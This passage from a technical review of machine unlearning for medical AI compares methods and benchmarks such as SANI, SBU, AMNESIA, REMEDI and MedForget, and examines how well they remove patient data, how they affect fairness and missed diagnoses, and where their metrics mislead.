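- **Repair alone** kept the most utility but left the most identifiers. After one pass, it had raised BERT's privacy score by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 for SANI.
- **Pruning**, which resets neurons throughout the model before the same repair, protected privacy about as well as SANI but lost some utility.
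- **A new fine-tuning run that never predicts identifiers** served as the standard. By the end, SANI's privacy score was close to this model's, and BERT predicted ordinary words as well as it had before unlearning.

Repair alone accounts for much of the early gain, so the reset only partly explains why SANI works. The reset also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and the repair loss has no term that removes identifiers from them. As with refusal training, a name may become less likely only because other words have become more likely.

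In a second experiment, Boutet and Magnana took the standard version of BERT and tried to remove 380 names and other terms that appear in books it was trained on. The model produced these terms 470,000 times before the removal, 60,000 times after one pass and 30,000 times after two. However, the rarest terms became slightly more common in its output. The researchers attribute this to the model having fewer words left to predict, which makes each rare word more likely. In a hospital, a rare surname can identify a patient far more easily than a common one, so an average over all names could hide the worst leaks. They did not report whether this also happened with the medical notes.

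SANI also needs the original notes for its repair phase, so a hospital that has lost the right to use them could not run it. If the hospital can still use the notes, it could instead repeat the fine-tuning without the identifiers, though this would take more computation.

### Protecting four levels of medical knowledge

*Hierarchical Dual-Strategy Unlearning for Biomedical and Healthcare Intelligence* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing an entire subject from a model. The researchers tried to make a Qwen model with three billion weights unlearn surgery but keep the rest of its medical knowledge. They used 4,183 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. The 782 questions labelled as surgery formed the forget set.

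The method sorts medical concepts into four levels and gives each level two settings, one for how strongly to protect other knowledge and one for how strongly to unlearn.

| Level | Protection (α) | Unlearning (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental biomedical | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General clinical | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Specialty-specific | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Surgical | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each training step then has four parts:

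1. Software calculates the gradient for a batch of surgical questions, g_f, and for a batch of other questions, g_r.
2. It subtracts some or all of the overlap between them: g_f − α (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.
3. It combines gradient ascent along the remaining surgical gradient with ordinary training on the other questions. It gives more weight to tokens that matter mainly for surgery, according to β.
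4. It limits the size of the step and adds random noise.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and a surgical gradient g_f = (3, 4). With α = 1, the surgical gradient becomes (0, 4). Moving in that direction makes the surgical answers less likely and, for a small step, leaves the other answers alone. With α = 0.2, the gradient becomes (2.4, 4), which unlearns faster but also damages the other answers. The method uses α = 1 for fundamental concepts and α = 0.2 for surgical ones.

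The training changes about 3.25 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model, although the paper's conclusion gives the share as 3.1%. Nearly all of these parameters are in a detachable LoRA adapter.

### What 82.7% forgetting means

Zhang and colleagues report a forgetting rate of 82.7% and a preservation rate of 88.5% as their main result. They give no formula for either rate, but their other results show how the numbers arise. AILS-NTUA, in the table below, won a 2025 unlearning competition. The last column is the AUC of a membership inference attack, which is the chance that the attack ranks a training example above one the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

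| Method | Surgical accuracy | Forgetting rate | Preservation rate | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.2% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 8.8% | 91.2% | 79.8% | 0.525 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 73.2% | 81.4% | 0.645 |
| AILS-NTUA | 21.1% | 78.9% | 84.1% | 0.590 |
| Dual-strategy | 17.3% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 0.555 |

For every model except the original, the forgetting rate is 100% minus accuracy on surgical questions. The preservation rate is accuracy on the other questions, which fell by only 0.7 points from the original model's 89.2%.

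The 82.7% forgetting rate is the share of surgical questions the model got wrong, which is different from the share of surgical knowledge it lost. MedMCQA questions have four options, so a model that picked at random would get about 75% of them wrong. A rate above 75% may mean that the model avoids the right answer, which would require some knowledge of that answer, or that some of its outputs were not valid choices. The retrained model's accuracy of 8.8% is even stranger, since a model that had never seen the surgical questions should get at least the 25% or so expected from guessing.

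The rates don't show whether a model that picks the wrong option could still describe the operation correctly in free text. Surgical knowledge also appears outside the questions labelled as surgery. Obstetrics and gynaecology involves many operations, and the unlearned model still got 88.7% of the questions in that field right. The method may have taught the model to fail on questions that resemble the surgical set.

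Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Gradient ascent should make surgical words harder to predict, but Zhang and colleagues report that the loss on them fell from 2.1 to 0.3, which would mean the model got better at predicting them. They also combine the two rates in a single score, defined as a harmonic mean. They report scores of 0.847 for their method and 0.782 for retraining, but their formula gives 0.855 and 0.851, which are nearly equal.

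The membership inference result is more relevant to privacy. The attack's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.555, close to the retrained model's 0.525. Much of that drop depended on the added noise. The paper's privacy score implies an AUC of about 0.68 without it.

The noise also gives the method differential privacy, a formal guarantee that any one example can have only a limited effect on the result of training. But the guarantee covers only the unlearning steps, which start from a model that has already learned the questions, so it does not show that the earlier learning is gone.

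Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on mental health questions. The forgetting rate was 79.4% for anxiety, and accuracy on other conditions was 89.1%. The researchers suggest the method could help hospitals meet requests to delete patient data, but they did not test this, since both datasets consist of questions about medicine.

### Models that read images

*From Learning to Unlearning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MLLMU-Med, and tests five existing unlearning methods on LLaVA-Med, a seven-billion-parameter medical model that answers questions about scans and photographs. The paper does not propose a new unlearning method.

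The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the researchers planted invented names, contact details and appointment dates in 351 training examples about radiology images. In the second, they planted wrong diagnoses and outdated advice in 300 examples about skin disease. The table gives the percentage of word overlap between the model's answers and the planted or correct answers.

| Model | Private data, forget set | Private data, retain set | Wrong facts, forget set | Wrong facts, retain set |
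|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.4 | 8.0 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 71.1 | 77.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.6 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 58.4 |
| Gradient difference | 44.3 | 76.9 | 16.1 | 27.6 |
| KL minimisation | 49.7 | 77.0 | 39.7 | 47.1 |
| Refusal training | 25.5 | 77.6 | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| Refusal training with KL | 64.0 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

After refusal training, the model's score on private data nearly returned to its original level, which Xu and colleagues interpret as effective removal. The score cannot establish removal, because the answer "I don't know" shares few words with a patient's address even if the model's weights still encode the address.

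No method successfully removed the wrong facts. Refusal training had no effect on them, and gradient difference reduced them only by badly damaging knowledge the model should have kept. Gradient difference also went too far, scoring half as high as the model that had never seen the wrong facts. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of the images and the complexity of the knowledge. For a hospital, this task is the closest to removing an outdated treatment rule, but the benchmark does not measure whether the model gives the correct advice afterwards.

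The researchers also split the private data into three batches and unlearned them one after another. Refusal training barely lowered the overlap for the first batch, from 70.1 to 67.6, but lowered it to 1.4 for the third. They scored each batch only in its own round, so the results do not show how later rounds affected earlier batches. A patient whose request came first might have had little protection, at least until the next round.

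### Facts that survive outside the weights

Many newer systems are agents, which can use tools and keep a written memory between sessions. An agent might store a patient's allergy as a note, mention it in a summary and look up either later. Changing the model's weights does not remove these copies. If the weights still encode the fact, the model could also write it back into a cleared memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this problem "backflow".

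Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory first and then the weights:

1. It blocks the agent from retrieving the unwanted entries.
2. It follows a record of which summaries and other notes came from those entries. It deletes any that have no other source, and keeps those that also draw on permitted entries.
3. It deletes the original entries.
4. It trains the model to answer the forgotten questions like a model with random weights, which has no preference for the right answer, while ordinary training preserves the rest.

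Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with eight billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. In the main experiment, the forget set was 100 questions from medical licensing exams. Retrieval of the deleted entries fell from 100% to zero. When the researchers tested the memory, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%. The full model's accuracy on those questions fell less, from 89.3% to 73.0%, and its accuracy on other test questions was 92.5%. The AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.637 to 0.552.

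The 73% is hard to interpret without comparison to a model that was never trained on those questions, since general medical knowledge would be enough to answer many of them. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SBU as a controlled prototype whose results do not establish complete removal. It also found no test of whether the information returned after later updates.

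Summaries that combine deleted notes with permitted ones are a particular risk, because they may still state the deleted facts unless the system rewrites them. The survey describes an audit in which researchers planted made-up facts in 50 conversation histories and then deleted the original messages. On the audit's leakage scale, where zero means none of the planted text came back, the worst result with one model was 0.20. Rewriting the summaries reduced it to 0.11, and purging every copy reduced it to zero.

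General-purpose agents do badly at forgetting information on request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something from earlier conversations. No system fully met more than 1.5% of the requests. The systems either left the information recoverable by simple attacks or deleted much more than the user had asked. The tests did not change any model weights.

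Testing the weights alone can also mislead. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to forget invented authors, then connected each model to a memory and a search tool. With one model, KL minimisation had the best forgetting score of three methods when they tested the weights, but the worst when they tested the whole agent. Overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 16.8% to 36.9%. The agent can't have looked the answers up, because according to the paper neither the memory nor the search tool held any record of the forgotten authors. Overlap on retained authors also rose, from 19.1% to 63.0%, so the extra context may simply have helped a damaged model write better answers.

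### What developers' own tests can show

Developers who test their own method choose the data, the methods to compare it with and the measure of success. Their results can show that the method changes a model's behaviour under those conditions, and testing it with and without each component can show which components matter. The results are much weaker evidence that one method is better than another. STEU, SANI, the dual-strategy method and SBU share no main dataset, and none of the papers compares its method with any of the other three.

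The result can also depend on the choice of measure. STEU comes out ahead on the number of weights changed, which does not measure how much knowledge was removed. Xu and colleagues, who had no unlearning method of their own to promote, reported the least encouraging medical results in their image benchmark.

The table records whether each paper ran four tests that could reveal suppressed information.

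| Work | Paraphrased questions | Membership inference | Further training to restore the material | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | No | No | No | No |
| SANI | No | No | No | No |
| Dual-strategy method | No | Yes | No | No |
| MLLMU-Med | No | No | No | No |
| SBU | No, but it queried the agent again after deletion | Yes | No | No |

Membership inference is the only one of the four tests that any of these papers used. A model can pass it and still retain what it learned from the examples it was meant to forget, particularly if the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data.

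None of the five papers removed one patient's complete record from a model and compared the result with a model trained without that record. Davoudi and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues come closer to this with benchmarks built on patient notes. *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (2025) also comes closer, for models that also read images.

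## Benchmark comparisons on patient data, and the effect on other patients

A benchmark scores several existing methods in the same way on the same data, so it usually compares them more fairly than their developers' own tests do. Three benchmarks now use patient records. *AMNESIA* (May 2026) and *REMEDI* (June 2026) use clinical text. *MedForget* (Wu, Patil and colleagues, 2025) pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Its revised version, published in 2026, is titled *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*.

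| Benchmark | Records | What the model does | Smallest deletion | Retrained model for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMNESIA | 8,820 published patient notes | Answers questions in free text | 441 patients | No |
| REMEDI | 39,250 intensive-care records | Predicts ten diagnoses | 64 records | Yes |
| MedForget | Chest X-rays with reports | Answers questions about images | A quarter of the report sections | Only for whole institutions |

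None of the three deletes a single patient, although that is probably the request a hospital would get most often.

### How AMNESIA works

Davoudi and colleagues took their notes from PMC-Patients, a public collection of case descriptions from medical journals. One OpenAI model sorted the notes into 11 disease categories by title, and another wrote eight question-and-answer pairs for each note, 70,560 in total. Half of the questions ask for a fact in the note, and the other half require reasoning from at least two findings. No question includes a patient's name, age or sex.

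A panel of three other language models checked samples of this material. It approved 97.6% of 1,000 question-answer pairs and 91.8% of 900 disease labels. A biology student also checked the 900 labels and accepted 870.

One weakness is that the notes come from published reports. The base model, Llama 3-8B, may already have been trained on them, so no one can tell how much of the information a perfect unlearning method should leave in the model.

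Davoudi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all the notes and on six of the eight questions per patient. They then tried to make it unlearn 5% to 25% of the 8,820 patients (441 to 2,205 people). In one series they picked these patients at random. In each of the others, they picked only patients with one kind of disease: cancer, an infectious or immune disease, or a cardiovascular disease. The largest cancer set contains 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients, leaving only 464 outside it.

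The comparison included RMU, which scrambles activations, along with SimNPO, gradient difference and KL minimisation. Each method ran for three passes through the data, and the final version of the model was scored. A different stopping point might have helped the methods that collapsed.

### What the scores measure

The benchmark compares each of the model's answers with a reference answer in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

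- **ROUGE-L recall** is the share of the reference wording that appears in the answer in the same order.
- **Exact memorisation** is the share of tokens that match the reference in the same position.
- **Cosine similarity** is how close the two answers are in meaning, according to a medical language model.
- **Entailment** is how far a second model judges the answer to agree with the reference.

A fifth measure, token entropy, describes how varied the answer's words are. It is zero when the answer repeats a single token.

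The **utility score** is the harmonic mean of all five measures on the retained patients. If four of the measures are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.74 but the harmonic mean is 0.35.

The **forgetting score** is the harmonic mean of 1 minus each of the first four measures, calculated on the forgotten patients, so it is high when the answers are unlike the reference answers. It leaves out token entropy, so a model that answers every question by repeating one word would get a nearly perfect score. To catch this, the benchmark also has a **degradation score**, the share of answers about forgotten patients that have zero entropy.

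The **leakage score** looks for medical terms. Software extracts disease-related keywords from the patient's note, the question and the reference answer, and gives each keyword i a weight sᵢ. The score for an answer is

(sum of sᵢ for keywords that appear in the answer) / (sum of all sᵢ)

If the keywords are "sarcoma" (weight 1.2), "chemotherapy" (1.1) and "resection" (1.05), an answer that contains only "sarcoma" scores 1.2 / 3.35, or 36%.

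The design's main gap is that it has no model retrained without the data to be forgotten. That model's forgetting and leakage scores would show when a method has forgotten the right amount. The benchmark instead scores more forgetting as better.

### Patients chosen at random

When Davoudi and colleagues randomly chose which patients the model should forget, no method clearly worked. RMU and SimNPO kept utility above 0.9 on factual questions and above 0.75 on reasoning questions, but their forgetting scores stayed below 0.15 regardless of the number of patients. KL minimisation scored above 0.9 on forgetting and close to zero on utility, because the model mostly repeated tokens.

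Gradient difference kept utility at about 0.9 for forget sets of up to 15%, but utility collapsed at 20% and 25%. Davoudi and colleagues describe the method as balancing forgetting and utility at the smaller sizes, but the leakage results cast doubt on this at 5%. The model's answers about forgotten patients at that size contained as many of the keywords as RMU's did, so it had probably forgotten little.

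Randomly chosen patients are hard to unlearn because they resemble the patients the model should still know. A pneumonia note to be forgotten and one to be retained share most of their vocabulary and medical content, so either the forget and retain terms in the loss roughly cancel out, or the forget term dominates and the model breaks.

The researchers then tested the models on the two questions per patient held out of training. The RMU and SimNPO models answered these about as well as the original model, so new questions could still draw out information from the notes. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that the models forget particular questions rather than the underlying notes. A simpler explanation fits the RMU and SimNPO models better, since they had not forgotten the old questions either.

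The answers also may not show what the models remembered. The fine-tuning examples placed the patient's note before each question, and if the tests did too, the models could have read the answers in the note. But the procedure for the leakage score gives the model only the question, which suggests that the tests left the note out.

### Forgetting patients with the same disease

The results changed when all the forgotten patients had the same kind of disease. RMU's forgetting score was still below 0.2 for the smallest set of cancer patients, but it rose to about 0.6 for the largest. Scores were similar on new questions, so these models had lost more than the answers they were trained on.

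The other cancer patients paid for this. The table gives utility on questions about retained patients.

| Method | Disease of forgotten patients | Same disease, smallest forget set | Same disease, largest forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Cancer | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| SimNPO | Cancer | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| RMU | Infectious or immune | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Infectious or immune | 0.84 | 0.53 |

For retained patients with other diseases, utility stayed between about 0.90 and 0.95. Gradient difference and KL minimisation did much more damage, leaving utility near zero for patients with the same disease and between 0.50 and 0.77 for everyone else.

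The unlearning itself caused the fall to 0.37, not a shortage of cancer notes. The model had trained on the questions in this comparison, and a model retrained on the 464 remaining cancer patients would presumably have learned their answers just as well as the original did. RMU and SimNPO seem to have damaged the model's general knowledge of cancer because that was easier than separating one cancer patient from another.

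The retain set also offered less protection as the forget set grew. Cancer patients made up 27% of the retained patients after the smallest cancer deletion but only 7% after the largest, so few training examples remained to preserve the model's knowledge of cancer cases. This can't fully explain the harm, because the largest infectious disease deletion removed a greater share of its category (90%, against 83% for the largest cancer deletion) and did less harm.

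Few hospitals would delete data on 83% of their cancer patients, but it could happen if a cancer registry withdrew its data or a research licence expired. Davoudi and colleagues warn that a batch of deletion requests could worsen care for patients who did not request deletion. Their results are less alarming for a single request, because even the 441-patient deletion left utility on the other cancer patients at 0.83 with the gentler methods, although those methods had produced almost no forgetting at that point.

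### Why near-zero leakage can be a bad sign

The two methods with the best leakage scores broke the model, so leakage scores alone are not enough to choose a method. The table gives the results for the largest forget sets, with the degradation score on factual questions in the last column.

| Forget set | Method | Leakage, factual | Leakage, reasoning | Answers that repeat one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
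| 25%, all cancer | Gradient difference | 0.2% | 0.3% | 87.5% |
| 25%, all cancer | KL minimisation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95.4% |
| 25%, all cancer | RMU | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 25%, all cancer | SimNPO | 12.1% | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| 25%, random | Gradient difference | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 25%, random | KL minimisation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 25%, random | RMU | 14.5% | 25.3% | 0.4% |
| 25%, random | SimNPO | 14.4% | 23.1% | 0.4% |

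After unlearning randomly chosen patients with gradient difference, the model answered every factual question about them by repeating a single token. These answers leak nothing because they contain no medical terms, but they don't show that the weights have lost the information, since a model that can't form a sentence couldn't state the information even if its weights still encoded it.

The higher scores also need careful interpretation. RMU retained almost all the information about the random patients, yet it leaked only 14.5% and 25.3% of the keywords. A correct answer to one question mentions few of the terms in a whole note, so the practical maximum is far below 100%. RMU's drop from 24.6% to 12.7% on reasoning questions, as the cancer deletion grew from 5% to 25%, is large relative to that maximum. Some of the remaining score may not reflect leakage, because an answer counts as a leak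 even if it repeats a diagnosis given in the question or makes a reasonable guess that a cancer patient had chemotherapy.

One result doesn't fit the pattern. When KL minimisation was used to unlearn the smallest set of cardiovascular patients, leakage was below 1% and only about 7% of the factual answers repeated a single token. The model may have really forgotten these patients, or its answers may have been broken in a way the degradation score doesn't detect, such as alternating between two words. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

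The leakage score also requires an exact keyword match. A model could reveal a patient's heart attack without using any of the keywords by describing it as "blocked blood flow to the heart muscle."

### REMEDI and the problem of doing nothing

Sharma and colleagues used two small medical language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, that predict diagnoses instead of writing answers. Both were fine-tuned on the intensive-care notes in the MIMIC-III database to recognise ten common conditions. The notes include only what a doctor would know at admission, such as the patient's symptoms, history and current medicines.

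The benchmark has three kinds of forget set. The simplest contains 64 to 512 randomly chosen records. In the second, half the records closely resemble retained ones, for example in patient demographics or admission timing. The third contains 3% to 5% of the training data, up to 1,513 records, as might happen if an institution withdrew its data.

Besides gradient ascent, with and without a retain term, Sharma and colleagues tested three methods from image classification and other fields:

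- **Adversarial unlearning** raises the loss on the forgotten records while training on altered copies of them, in order to protect the rest. One version also protects the model's most important weights.
- **Bad Teacher** trains the model to imitate a poor model on the forgotten records and a good one on the others.
- **SCRUB** alternates between moving away from the original model's predictions on the forgotten records and staying close to them elsewhere.

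The table gives BioLinkBERT's F1 scores after it unlearned 128 records, half of which had close matches in the retain set. The last column is a membership inference score, 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, so zero means the attack did no better than random guessing.

| Model | F1, test set | F1, forget set | F1, retain set | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
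| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, protected weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCRUB best balances utility and privacy. It was also the only method that kept BioBERT close to the retrained model at every forget set size.

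A hospital that ignored the request would keep using the original model. On the three F1 scores, that model is closer on average to the retrained model than any unlearned model is, and the same holds in the benchmark's test with 64 randomly chosen records. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark by changing almost nothing. SCRUB made the model slightly better at diagnosing the patients it was supposed to forget, while retraining made it slightly worse.

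The membership scores can't show whether unlearning removed traces of the patient records, because the original model's score was already close to zero. In the 64-record test it was 0.03, while the retrained model, which was trained without the records, scored 0.07. Either the attack is too weak to find traces, or fine-tuning on ten diagnosis labels leaves little trace of any one patient. A stronger attack on the original model could distinguish between these explanations.

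REMEDI does reliably show which methods ruin a clinical model. Plain gradient ascent reduced F1 to 0.06 even when unlearning only 128 of 30,257 records. Sharma and colleagues partly attribute such failures to diagnoses that often occur together, such as diabetes and coronary artery disease. Their procedure may have made some failures look worse. They report keeping the version of each model with the lowest validation F1, which would be the most damaged one, unless "lowest" is a mistake.

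### MedForget and deletions of different sizes

Wu and colleagues built MedForget to compare deletion requests of different sizes. A patient might ask a hospital to delete one paragraph of a report, for example, or a hospital might withdraw everything it contributed. The benchmark arranges X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset, into four levels: institution, patient, study and report section. Each invented institution has several patients, each patient has several imaging studies, and each study has a report with sections such as the findings and the radiologist's impression. At each level, the forget set contains a quarter of the items and everything beneath them.

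The first version had 3,840 questions about 64 patients, and the revised version has 20,480 items. The revision also adds a retrained model and CHIP, a new method by the same researchers. To unlearn a patient, CHIP compares the model's average activations for that patient with those for other patients at the same institution. It then edits selected weights to remove the directions that set the patient apart.

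The table gives the revised results for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, after it unlearned whole institutions. Scores run from 0 to 100, with three quarters of each score based on GPT-4o's rating of the answer's accuracy and the rest on word overlap. MANU zeroes the weights of the neurons that respond most to the forget set.

| Model | Forgotten institutions | Retained institutions | General medical questions |
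|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 98.3 | 60.3 |
| Retrained | 19.1 | 97.6 | 59.4 |
| CHIP | 38.6 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| Gradient difference | 42.2 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| MANU | 43.0 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| KL minimisation | 43.4 | 47.7 | 58.7 |
| NPO | 44.7 | 47.5 | 56.2 |

The retrained model's scores on the two groups of institutions differ by 78.5 points, compared with 14.6 for CHIP, the best of the unlearning methods. After every method, the model still scored about twice as high as it should on the forgotten institutions and lost nearly half of its performance on the others. Most of the apparent forgetting is general damage to answers about this dataset. Wu and colleagues state that none of the methods erases data well enough to satisfy a regulator.

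Deleting patients lowered the score on general medical questions from 57.7 for the original model to between 31.6 and 38.3 for the unlearned models. Deleting whole institutions did much less harm, although it should be the larger change. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately for each level, so different settings may explain this. In their first version, general performance fell steadily as the deletions grew broader.

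That first version also included a reconstruction test, in which researchers asked each unlearned model to produce a deleted section of a report and gave it more and more context about the study, patient and institution the X-ray came from. Models that had unlearned only sections or studies were easier to exploit, scoring about 13 to 20, compared with about 9 to 16 for models that had unlearned whole patients or institutions.

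The difference makes sense because if a hospital deletes only the radiologist's impression, the model still knows the findings from the same X-ray and the patient's earlier reports. Identifying the patient may help it use them. A perfectly retrained model might also do fairly well on this test, because a radiologist's impression mostly follows from the findings. Wu and colleagues did not retrain a model for these smaller deletions, so they can't separate what the model remembered from what it worked out.

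The scores don't support the paper's description of the regenerated text as highly faithful. The original model scored about 98 on the forget set, and a score of 20 is close to what the section-level models got without extra context. The ranges for small and large deletions also overlap. The test shows that a narrow deletion is weaker than a broad one, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover a patient's report from the model.

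The smallest possible forget set may therefore not be the safest for a hospital, even when a patient asks it to delete only one report.

### Fairness between groups after deletion

Two further studies examined how unlearning affects the patients whose data remains. Both used small clinical classifiers, not language models, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen in a language model.

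In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained models on hospital data from Britain and the United States to predict COVID-19, shock or death in hospital from vital signs, blood tests and similar measurements. After training each model, they used five existing methods to delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the records and checked whether its errors affected some ethnic groups or hospitals more than others.

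One of their measures is the standard deviation across groups of the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the model catches. Zero means that the model catches the same share in every group. With only two groups, a standard deviation of 0.04 corresponds to a gap of eight percentage points, such as 80% against 72%.

The table shows the results for predicting deaths in intensive care after a 10% deletion. AUROC is another name for AUC, measured here on those predictions.

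| Model | Spread between ethnic groups | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.041 | 0.853 |
| Retrained | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.057 | 0.747 |
| Certified removal | 0.068 | 0.791 |
| Gradient ascent with frozen layers | 0.078 | 0.796 |
| SCRUB | 0.075 | 0.784 |
| Orthogonal gradients | 0.075 | 0.780 |
| Fair unlearning | 0.036 | 0.811 |

Retraining without the deleted records hardly changed the spread, while the five existing methods increased it by 39% to 90%, so the harm came from the unlearning methods rather than the loss of data. In a comparison between British hospitals, however, retraining after a 10% deletion doubled the spread from 0.013 to 0.026, although both figures are small.

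Chen and colleagues report that existing methods made results less fair on every dataset, by as much as 115% after a 5% deletion, but their detailed results are more mixed. At one British hospital trust, for instance, three of the five methods slightly reduced the spread between ethnic groups. That trust had only 210 COVID-19 cases and 85% of its patients were white, so a few patients could have changed the result for a small group. Most of the differences on the larger datasets also show less fairness.

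Their remedy, fair unlearning, is the last row of the table. It calculates three gradients, which serve to forget the deleted records, keep the model accurate and make its errors more equal. Then it removes from the forgetting gradient g whatever overlaps with the other two:

g − (g·u)u − (g·v)v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the accuracy and fairness gradients. For a small enough step, the forgetting update then leaves accuracy and fairness unchanged. The dual-strategy method for surgical knowledge used the same idea to protect other medical topics.

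Fair unlearning usually made predictions fairer than before the deletion. The comparison with five existing methods favours it because none of them trains for fairness. Ordinary retraining with the same fairness objective would be a tougher comparison. Fair unlearning was less accurate than retraining, with an AUROC of 0.811 against 0.847 in the table. These networks are small enough that a hospital could probably just retrain them, as Porter and colleagues advise for small models. Chen and colleagues reply that requests may come too often for that, and that clinics may lack the hardware.

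Deleted records were easier to detect when fewer were deleted. When the researchers deleted 1% of the records in one American dataset, membership inference had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81 for all six unlearning methods. For the retrained model it was 0.49, close to chance. After a 10% deletion, the unlearned models' scores were also near 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small deletion barely changes the model, so it still treats the deleted records like training data. This is a problem for individual requests, which would delete far less than 1%.

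They also propose limits for repeated deletions. A 3% to 5% fall in AUROC would lead to closer monitoring, a 5% to 10% fall to a review of whether to retrain, and a larger fall to immediate retraining. Based on the results in the table, gradient ascent would fail these limits at once. A hospital would need similar limits for each group of patients, because an acceptable overall score can hide a large loss for one group.

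### Missed diagnoses after deletion

In *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, Falcao and Cordeiro asked whether unlearning changes which mistakes a model makes. They trained an image classifier to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, then deleted 20% of its training images. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from their reported rates, for the test set of 392 malignant and 1,613 benign images.

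| Method | Cancers missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90 | 274 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained images | 114 | 210 | 0.79 |
| Random labels | 125 | 161 | 0.79 |
| SalUn | 110 | 194 | 0.80 |
| SalUn-CRA | 86 | 242 | 0.81 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on malignant images and its accuracy on benign images, hardly changes. But the model that unlearned with random labels missed about 35 more cancers than the retrained model. Its fewer false alarms offset these misses in the average.

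Whether that is worse depends on how much weight each mistake gets. If a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm, random labels do better than retraining, with an average penalty per image of about 0.14 against 0.18. Falcao and Cordeiro also tried counting a missed cancer as 20 times as bad, and retraining then did better, with about 1.04 against 1.33. They acknowledge that there is no agreed ratio, but few doctors would treat the two mistakes as equal.

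The suggested cause is the labels used for unlearning. The random-label method gives each deleted image a wrong label and trains the model on it. With only two classes, the wrong label for a cancer is always "benign", so the model learns to overlook cancers. SalUn also trains on wrong labels but changes only the weights most relevant to the deleted images.

The paper's own version, SalUn-CRA, trains the model to give malignant images a 50% probability for each class and keeps the wrong labels only for benign images. This removed the extra missed cancers.

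The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because fine-tuning on the retained images, which uses no wrong labels, still missed about 24 more cancers than retraining. The effect was also much weaker when the researchers deleted half of the skin images. The three existing methods then caught 74% to 75% of cancers, compared with 76% after retraining. On images of bowel tissue, every method was within two percentage points of retraining. The worst result comes from one dataset and one deletion size, and some of it may be due to chance.

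Unlearning one patient's note could make a language model that suggests diagnosis codes less likely to suggest the correct codes for similar patients. A hospital could test for this by comparing the unlearned model's missed diagnoses, for each disease and patient group, with those of the original model and of a model retrained without the note. Published results on the medical language-model benchmarks do not yet include these comparisons.

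## Tests that question the unlearned model

Most of the scores so far come from asking the unlearned model a fixed set of questions, worded much like those in its training. In *AMNESIA*, new questions about the same patients could still draw out information from their notes. Other researchers reword questions until the model answers, ask about related facts, or read the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The amount of leakage they find depends heavily on how they measure it, and the usual measures have gaps that matter for medical text.

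### Text overlap

The simplest measure is text overlap, usually ROUGE-L recall. If the reference text is a forgotten record that states, "The biopsy showed no evidence of cancer," ROUGE-L recall is the share of those words that the model's answer repeats in the same order.

| Model's answer | Overlap | Does it leak the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The biopsy showed evidence of cancer | 0.86 | No, it states the opposite |
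| Her tissue sample was benign | 0 | Yes |

In a medical note, one word or digit can reverse the meaning, so overlap can be badly wrong in both directions.

The score also needs a baseline, because questions usually contain some of the wording of their answers. In *TOFU*, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before training on them and 0.98 afterwards. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), the newer Llama 3.2 3B scored 82% to 87% on the authors to be forgotten before unlearning, and models retrained without those authors scored 38% to 41%. A score of 40% after unlearning is therefore about right, while 5% probably means the model is avoiding the answer.

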